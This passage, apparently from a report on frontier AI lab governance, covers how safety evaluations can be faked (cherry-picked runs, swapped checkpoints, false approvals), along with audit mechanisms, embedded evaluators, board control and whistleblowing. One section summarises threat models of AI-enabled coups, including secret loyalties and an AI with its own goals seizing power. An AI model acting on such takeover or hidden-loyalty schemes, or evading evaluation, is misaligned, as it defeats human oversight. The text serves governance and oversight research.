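Here *q* is the chance of a low score in one run and *k* is the number of runs. If *q* is 13% and *k* is 10, the chance of at least one low score is about 76%. The score in her report would be genuine, and an auditor who checked it against the output of the run it came from would find nothing wrong.

Nina could also run a weak test and describe it as thorough. She might give the model one attempt at each task and no tools, though a real attacker would give it many attempts and a computer to work on. Weak testing is not dishonest if the tester admits it. METR said in 2025 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

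An evaluator could also test a different checkpoint from the one the lab releases. If she tests an early one and post-training then makes the model better at hacking, her report will be accurate about the early checkpoint but will understate the released model's hacking ability.

Finally, an insider could falsify the approval by writing backdated minutes for a sign-off meeting that never happened, or by falsely telling the release engineer that the committee has waived its review.

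All of these can also happen innocently, so an investigator needs evidence that separates fraud from carelessness.

| What an investigator finds | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A score that doesn't match the model's answers | A typing mistake or a bug in the grading program | The raw transcripts |
| One reported run out of ten | The other nine crashed or had the wrong settings | A list of every run, with the reason for discarding each |
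| A light test described as extensive | An honest view that this was enough | The hours, tools and number of attempts |
| A released checkpoint that nobody tested | A mix-up between files, or a late bug fix | The hashes of both checkpoints |
| An approval dated earlier than its log entry | Someone wrote up a real meeting late | The accounts of the people who supposedly attended |

### Mistakes and disagreements

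METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", apparently by mistake. METR called this a significant issue but did not accuse anyone of deceit. Based on evidence that appeared after the report, METR accepted its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the report itself had not shown this.

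The August report led to a dispute about interpretation, of a kind that honest experts can have over the same data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A summary can also omit important information without being false. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.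 The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions.

An investigator might check whether a team's errors mostly favour one conclusion. If a team has made ten errors and all ten made models look safer, chance is a poor explanation. This pattern can arise without fraud, though, because people tend to look for bugs only when a result is unwelcome.

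### What drug companies have to record

Drug companies face the same temptations as Nina, because they can lose a batch or a product if a test fails. Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a rule, 21 CFR Part 11, that applies when companies use computers to keep records the FDA requires.

Under Part 11, a company must check that its record-keeping software works and limit who can use it. The software must keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry, change and deletion, and a change must not hide what was there before. An electronic signature must include the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. It must also be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another. Companies must manage signatures so that using someone else's takes at least two people working together. In 2003 the FDA said it would not strictly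 enforce some of these requirements, including parts of the audit trail rule, but companies still had to meet the older rules on what to record.

Inspectors often use the acronym ALCOA to describe a good record, which should be attributable (to the person who made it), legible, contemporaneous (made at the time), original and accurate. These criteria rule out an invented score, which is inaccurate, and backdated minutes, which are not contemporaneous. But Nina's record of only her best run out of ten would arguably meet all five. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds that records should be consistent, enduring, available and complete, which covers the nine runs she left out.

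The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity prohibits "testing into compliance", which means testing one sample after another until one passes. Data integrity principles would not catch a weak test, because a company can keep perfect records of a test that was too easy.

### Volkswagen's clean exhausts

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that passed its tests through cheating. According to the statement of facts that the company later accepted in a US criminal case, its engineers realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well, so they designed software that could tell when a car was undergoing an official test.

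Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because the tests were predictable. A technician puts the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where emissions were up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The laboratories' records were accurate, since the technicians wrote down what came out of the exhaust during the test.

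The researchers who noticed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesels sold in the United States to be cleaner than those sold in Europe, and paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure their emissions on real roads. The engineers put portable equipment in three cars. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it.

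The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then offered a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and found that the update had not fixed the problem. In August 2015 an employee ignored instructions from supervisors and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted this in September, 16 months after the results were published. The software that changed the cars' behaviour during tests was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import goods, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

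For an AI lab, the equivalent of a road test is testing the model as customers receive it. An outside tester could use an ordinary account, so that the lab and the model could not easily detect the test. This would check the filters and instructions as well as the weights. The method could not cover a model that only the lab's staff use.

### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The version that earned this ranking was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released.

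Meta had said in its announcement, though not prominently, that the model on LMArena was a customised version. LMArena responded by changing its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the launch. LMArena allowed such tests and disputed some of the paper's conclusions. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors above the average by chance.

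An anonymous post made a more serious allegation, that Meta had mixed test questions into Llama 4's training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, said this was "simply not true" and that the company would never do it. He said problems in setting up the new models had caused the uneven quality that users reported. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had just left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist but had not led the Llama 4 team, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

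Meta clearly publicised a score from a different model than the one it released. Nobody has shown that Meta trained on test questions. The disputed scores measured the model's capability, not its safety, but swapping models in a safety evaluation would be the same trick as Nina's with the early checkpoint.

### Did a model need the safety board's approval?

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, this was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023.

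The dispute about a false approval concerns a later model, which the New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In a video deposition shown in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that this was false. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that she asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

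Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. An expert witness said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman defended his honesty in general terms. Asked by Molo whether he had misled people he worked with, he eventually replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reports. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company.

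One person has testified under oath that Altman gave Murati a false account of the lawyers' view. That testimony does not rule out that Altman had misunderstood what the lawyers told him. Murati asked Kwon for his opinion directly, as an auditor would, instead of relying on someone else's report of it. A lab could make this routine by requiring whoever waives a review to log the waiver and their reasons themselves, and by having the release software reject waivers entered by anyone else.

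### Making a result harder to fake

To stop Nina from choosing among ten runs, the lab can have someone outside her team log a fixed test plan before testing starts. The plan would state the questions, the number of runs, the tools and attempts the model gets, how to treat crashes, and what score triggers the safeguards. Evaluators often find during a test that they need to change something, so the plan should allow changes and extra tests as long as the report lists them.

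Recording the hash of the tested weights exposes a switched checkpoint. But labs often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, or compress it to run more cheaply, and either change alters the hash. The lab then has to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version. It should keep testing earlier versions too, since its own staff may already be using them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

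Keeping raw transcripts lets a second person regrade the answers. If Nina had changed 20 results out of 100, someone who regraded ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If she had changed only two, a sample of ten would probably miss both, so a lab should regrade everything when a score is close to a threshold. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received unredacted samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the review depended on. A lie is easier to prove later if it was a specific written answer than if it was a general assurance.

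Regrading can't reveal that somebody rigged a test before it started, so an independent team should also rerun some of the tests. If a model has roughly even odds of passing each of 100 tasks, chance alone will often make two honest runs differ by seven points or more. The team therefore needs many more tasks or repeated runs to detect small changes.

These controls work better if the evaluators do not report to the people who want to launch. Nina's bonus should not depend on the launch date, and a manager responsible for the product should not decide her promotion. Even a fixed test plan can be weak if she writes it alone, so someone who understands hacking, ideally from outside the lab, should judge whether the test is hard enough.

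### Attestable Audits

An outsider who wants to check a score usually has to get access to the lab's weights or trust what the lab reports. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid both, using confidential computing (the protected processors described earlier) to run the test where neither the lab nor the outsider can interfere.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will run and grade the test.
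2. A protected area of a processor, called an enclave, starts up from software that anyone can inspect. It creates a new encryption key, and the chip signs a statement of which software is running.
3. The lab and the auditor check that statement. The lab encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the questions and program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates the hashes and runs the test in a further sealed-off area, in case the model or the test contains malicious code.
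5. It releases one overall score and a signed certificate that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The certificate goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches. Each answer comes with signed proof that it came from a model with that score.

Before the test, an enclave can optionally compress a model that is too large and certify which original the compressed version came from.

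Under this system, Nina could not invent a score, switch checkpoints or practise on the questions, because only the auditor has them. She could still get a certificate for a test that was too easy, and the system does not check whether a sign-off committee met. It also suits fixed lists of questions better than open-ended testing, in which experts probe a model for days and change their approach as they learn.

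Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype with a small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights compressed to 4 bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The researchers expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could cut the overhead to about five times, but the chips they considered could not yet work together, and a frontier model would need several.

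Compressing a model can also lower its test score. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though other differences in the setup account for part of the gap. A gap that large could put a dangerous model under a safety threshold without anyone cheating. Users also have to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Running the test on several makers' chips would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's chips could then leak the model's weights.

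### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, even if the test is honest. Some of the worst risks may arise while a lab uses a model internally, and many depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees.

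In October 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, including owning no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

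METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architectures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic decides what falls into a category, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

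Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it showed.

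OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

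Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

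The limits on assessors' contact with staff may matter most for catching someone like Nina, because tips expose more fraud than any other method. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under that rule, a junior evaluator who had seen Nina discard nine runs would have to reveal herself to her employer before she could discuss it with Apollo in any depth. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

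### How they compare with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, government officials who work full-time inside the largest American banks. The examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the bank cannot remove them. Their agencies can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees.

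The objection about authority is right, and an evaluator who depends on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement. But METR has publicly criticised the evidence in two of Anthropic's risk reports despite its ties to the company. METR can also publish its findings, which bank examiners normally can't do because examination reports are confidential. Anthropic has said that by 15 December 2026 it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

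Evaluators could still miss fraud even if they had legal powers. Staff at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, may have opened two million accounts without customers' authorisation. In January 2010, government examiners based at the bank learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. Regulators did not fine the bank until 2016, and a review by the examiners' own agency in 2017 found no evidence that they had properly followed up the complaints.

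## What if the person breaking the rules is in charge?

Most of the controls described so far work only if a dishonest insider needs somebody else's permission, but a chief executive or head of research may be the person who grants it. International auditing standards therefore treat management override as a risk in every company, however honest its managers seem. Even when controls are excellent, an auditor has to check whether managers bypassed them. The standards require auditors to examine three things: accounting entries, especially odd ones made by hand or at the end of a quarter; managers' estimates, which may all be biased in the same direction; and large transactions with no clear business purpose.

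WorldCom, whose scandal helped bring about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, had divided its accounting work among several people. In 2000 its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, wanted the accounts to hide costs that were too high to satisfy investors. Two of the accountants he relied on, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, thought the entries he wanted were wrong and planned to resign. Sullivan talked them into staying, and they went on making false entries until 2002. Both pleaded guilty to fraud, and Vinson went to prison. Separation of duties is meant to make a fraudster need other people's help, and Sullivan did need it, but the people he needed depended on him for their jobs.

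### Three ways round a lab's controls

Suppose Victor is chief executive of the lab where Nina tests models. This time Nina has honestly reported that the new model completes 55 of 100 hacking tasks, so it needs extra safeguards and a two-month delay. Victor wants to launch now.

The person in charge could order an exception, telling the engineers who run the release software to let this one model through. He could pressure the person who signs off by hinting at her next promotion or telling her that the lawyers have already agreed. Or he could rewrite the policy so that only models that complete 60 tasks need the safeguards. The model would then comply, the sign-off would be genuine, and the log would show no exception.

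Rewriting the policy is the hardest of these to control, because labs sometimes have good reasons to do it. For example, a test may turn out to be a poor guide to what real attackers can do. The lab can still make abuse harder by keeping every version of the policy in a tamper-evident log, telling a board committee before a new version takes effect, and applying the old version to any model it has already tested.

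An outside reviewer looking for override could adapt the auditors' three checks. Instead of manual accounting entries, they would pull every exception and every score that somebody changed by hand. Instead of estimates, they would read the borderline judgements to see whether nearly all favoured a launch. They would also look for large computing jobs and exports of weights that were not part of any approved project.

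Unexplained computing jobs matter because an executive may want to use a powerful model without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as they are in service. It proposes rules on who may use such systems and under what conditions, and a dedicated board to oversee that use. The board would restrain Victor only if he could not appoint or dismiss its members.

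### Could a few people seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. According to Forethought's summary of their work, *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

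The forum version of *AI-enabled coups* explains that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse. It argues that AI will surpass top human experts at the work that matters most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and that a few people could control this AI. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, somebody could build in a secret loyalty, or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

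If all of this is right, a plotter needs far fewer accomplices, and there are fewer people who might expose the plan. A simple formula shows the effect:

chance that nobody reports the plan = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each person a plotter needs has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, a plan that needs 50 people stays secret about 0.5% of the time, and one that needs five people stays secret 59% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters would pick people they trust and hide the purpose from others. But the same reasoning applies to ordinary fraud. A lab that replaces engineers with AI agents loses potential witnesses, even if nobody there is planning a coup.

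There are good reasons to doubt the argument. Several companies train models of similar ability, so a government could use one lab's models to defend itself against another's. An AI company also has no army, and skill at planning or hacking does not by itself give anyone control of barracks and police stations. The argument therefore looks stronger when applied to a head of state who already commands troops, or to a lab that has pulled well ahead of its rivals. Stix and colleagues think a lab could pull ahead because automating its own research may let it keep extending its lead.

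A plotter would also have to trust the AI with a great deal, without being sure of its loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they assessed were not capable of sophisticated secret loyalties. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who relied on an AI in this way would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to take power instead, since the plotter could not easily use people to keep the AI under control. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it adds to the danger from a reckless one who goes ahead anyway.

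Nobody has attempted such a coup, so there is no record to help estimate how likely one is. A lab does not have to know this before it acts. Logging how executives use internal models, and requiring a second human for the most powerful uses, would help to expose a plot as well as lesser abuses, such as an executive using a model to break into a competitor's email.

### Who could stop a chief executive?

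WorldCom's internal auditors, employees who check the company's controls, exposed its fraud. Cynthia Cooper, who led the team, worked under Sullivan but could also go to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts. When her team questioned unusual entries in 2002, Sullivan asked her to postpone the work. She continued and took the matter to the committee. WorldCom soon announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion, which later grew to about $11 billion. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud.

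Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board, and examines whether the company's risk management works. Schuett thinks it could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to report to. He also concedes that it adds friction, that managers can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. At a lab, those auditors would need to know how to train and test a model, and people who know that could earn much more by doing it.

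The board should hire the head of internal audit, set their pay and approve any dismissal, so that it is harder for executives to influence the auditors. The auditors should also be able to read the logs directly instead of asking managers for extracts. The board then has to act on the auditors' findings, which managers at Barings Bank did not do.

At companies listed in the United States, the audit committee must appoint the firm that examines the accounts, so that managers cannot choose a lenient one. No equivalent custom exists for safety, and the embedded evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI work there only with the companies' consent.

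That leaves the board. A committee of directors with no job at the company can refuse Victor in a way his subordinates cannot. But directors meet occasionally, know less than he does, and usually see papers his staff prepared. To check a safety claim, the committee needs staff or advisers of its own and a rule that certain decisions must come to it.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes an unusually elaborate version of these checks. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

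Two groups hold most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share through their own company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

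The offering closed in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the final numbers from the prospectus: the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. One of the trust's choices needs an additional approval.

| Decision | Who makes it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electing four directors | The trust, with an additional approval for one seat | Public shareholders have no say |
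| Electing the other three | The founders | Public shareholders can vote but cannot win |
| Ordinary shareholder proposals | The founders | The trust has no vote, and public shareholders cannot win |
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees | A board committee gets advance notice |
| Running the company, including model releases | Management | The board can step in, and the trust can replace the directors it elected |

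Public shareholders have the least influence. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The exception is when no majority of the founders agrees, in which case the founders' 50.1% of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The founders lose this 50.1% once there have been fewer than three of them at the company for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can direct it, so if only three were left, two people could outvote all other shareholders.

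On paper, the people who run Anthropic do not control the board that supervises them. If a future chief executive overruled the safety staff and ordered the release of a dangerous model, the four directors elected by the trust could outvote the three elected by the founders, and stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. If those four hesitated, the trust could replace them.

In practice this would be slow, and the model might be in use before the trustees heard of the dispute. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot veto a release themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), did not think he had seen any explicit rule that such decisions go to the board.

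A vacant seat can also weaken the majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the offering let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. One of the trust's four seats was vacant at the time, leaving three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines over a release, the decision would have gone to the chief executive.

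Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee works for Anthropic. They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Anthropic has used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations. That committee gets notice of new trustees, who oversee the board that oversees her. The notice does not give the committee a veto, but it gives a senior manager a chance to object before the trustees take office.

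### Who can remove the trust?

A trust that nobody can remove might abuse its power or become incompetent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, described a safeguard that let a large majority of stockholders intervene. The required majority grows over time. Critics objected that this safeguard defeated the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

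Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, defend the safeguard, which they call a "kill switch". Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it. They think the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission, and that Anthropic's investors were sensible to keep a kill switch.

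*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement governing the trust was secret until Anthropic published it with the share filing in October 2026. The founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that, according to the filing, carries votes only on certain limited matters, and they lose it if they join a competitor.

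If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need their employees' support to override the trust, which is better than being able to do it alone. But many employees own shares that would lose value if the trust held back a product, and employees' careers depend on the people they would be asked to restrain. A staff vote is therefore more useful against a founder who has lost employees' confidence than when everyone at the company is excited about the same launch.

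The main argument for giving so much power to founders and trustees is that investors would otherwise push for profit at the expense of safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the company's legal status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. The argument against is that the arrangement depends heavily on a few people's character, which Frazier calls a gamble. The trust's current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They might well recognise that a chief executive was lying about money, but they would probably need expert advice to recognise a lie about a hacking test.

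### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI has given its overseers a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, who have to work through directors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can itself halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports.

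However, the committee acts only after management has decided. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene only if it learns of a problem. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman misreported the lawyers' view of a safety review. If accurate, her testimony describes the kind of failure that would keep a committee from learning of a problem.

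Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they often have to supervise themselves. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends company board meetings without a vote. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) doubts that the rules will last. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

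OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make his removal last without support from staff and investors. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty, because the company would be worth very little if all its researchers left.

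### Reporting the boss

All of these bodies depend on somebody telling them what is happening and, as with ordinary fraud, that person is likely to be an employee.

Labs have not always made it easy for staff to report misconduct by their leaders. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. The following month a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. That October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In a policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of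 its safety rules, with a route to the board if the complaint was about the officer in charge of those rules.

An executive may try to find out who used such a channel. In 2016 Barclays, the British bank, received anonymous letters about a senior recruit, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author. They failed, and regulators fined Staley about £642,000 for the attempt. An executive at a lab that logs every file its staff open would be much more likely to succeed. The lab's investigators should therefore need approval from a board committee, not management, to search for the source of a complaint.

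California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these protections legally binding. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, it could protect someone who reports that a published safety result is fake. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

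Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, such as Victor, the company need not share it with that person.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Nina's junior evaluator would probably qualify, but a storage engineer who saw Victor copy the weights might not, and a contractor would not. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only when they report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 also does not protect somebody who goes to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

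### Secrets and warnings

Labs that want to stop leaks monitor large downloads, punish anyone who sends documents outside the lab, and tell staff to share as little as possible. A whistleblower may have to break these rules.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the alleged leak was a document containing ideas about safety and security, which he showed to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also says he was dismissed partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

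The lab has good reasons for strict secrecy. A file that proves a safety problem may also contain details of how to train the model, and an employee may misjudge which parts a competitor could use. A spy who is caught could also claim to be a whistleblower. If each of 3,000 employees could decide alone which secrets to release, one careless employee could expose them.

The employee's case is that secrecy rules let managers control the evidence against them. When the accused manager can decide what counts as confidential, an internal complaint may do nothing but warn him. And some of the most important concerns involve conduct that is dangerous but legal, which most whistleblower laws do not cover.

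Since 2016, federal law has offered a partial compromise by giving immunity under trade secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A lab should say plainly in every confidentiality agreement that staff may do this without asking permission, and it should not discipline anyone who does.

A tamper-evident log could reduce the conflict further, because it lets an employee identify evidence without taking it from the lab. Nina's junior evaluator could give the attorney general the dates of the nine discarded runs and the hash of the model, and the state could then demand the records from the lab. If Victor had deleted the records by then, the gap in the log would support the evaluator's account.

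## What do law and company policy require, and is it enough?

If the attorney general demanded the records and confirmed that Nina had discarded nine of her ten runs, the state would still have to show that the lab broke a law before penalising it. The American laws written for frontier labs are new, and on security they mostly require a lab to describe its practices and follow them.

### California's SB 53

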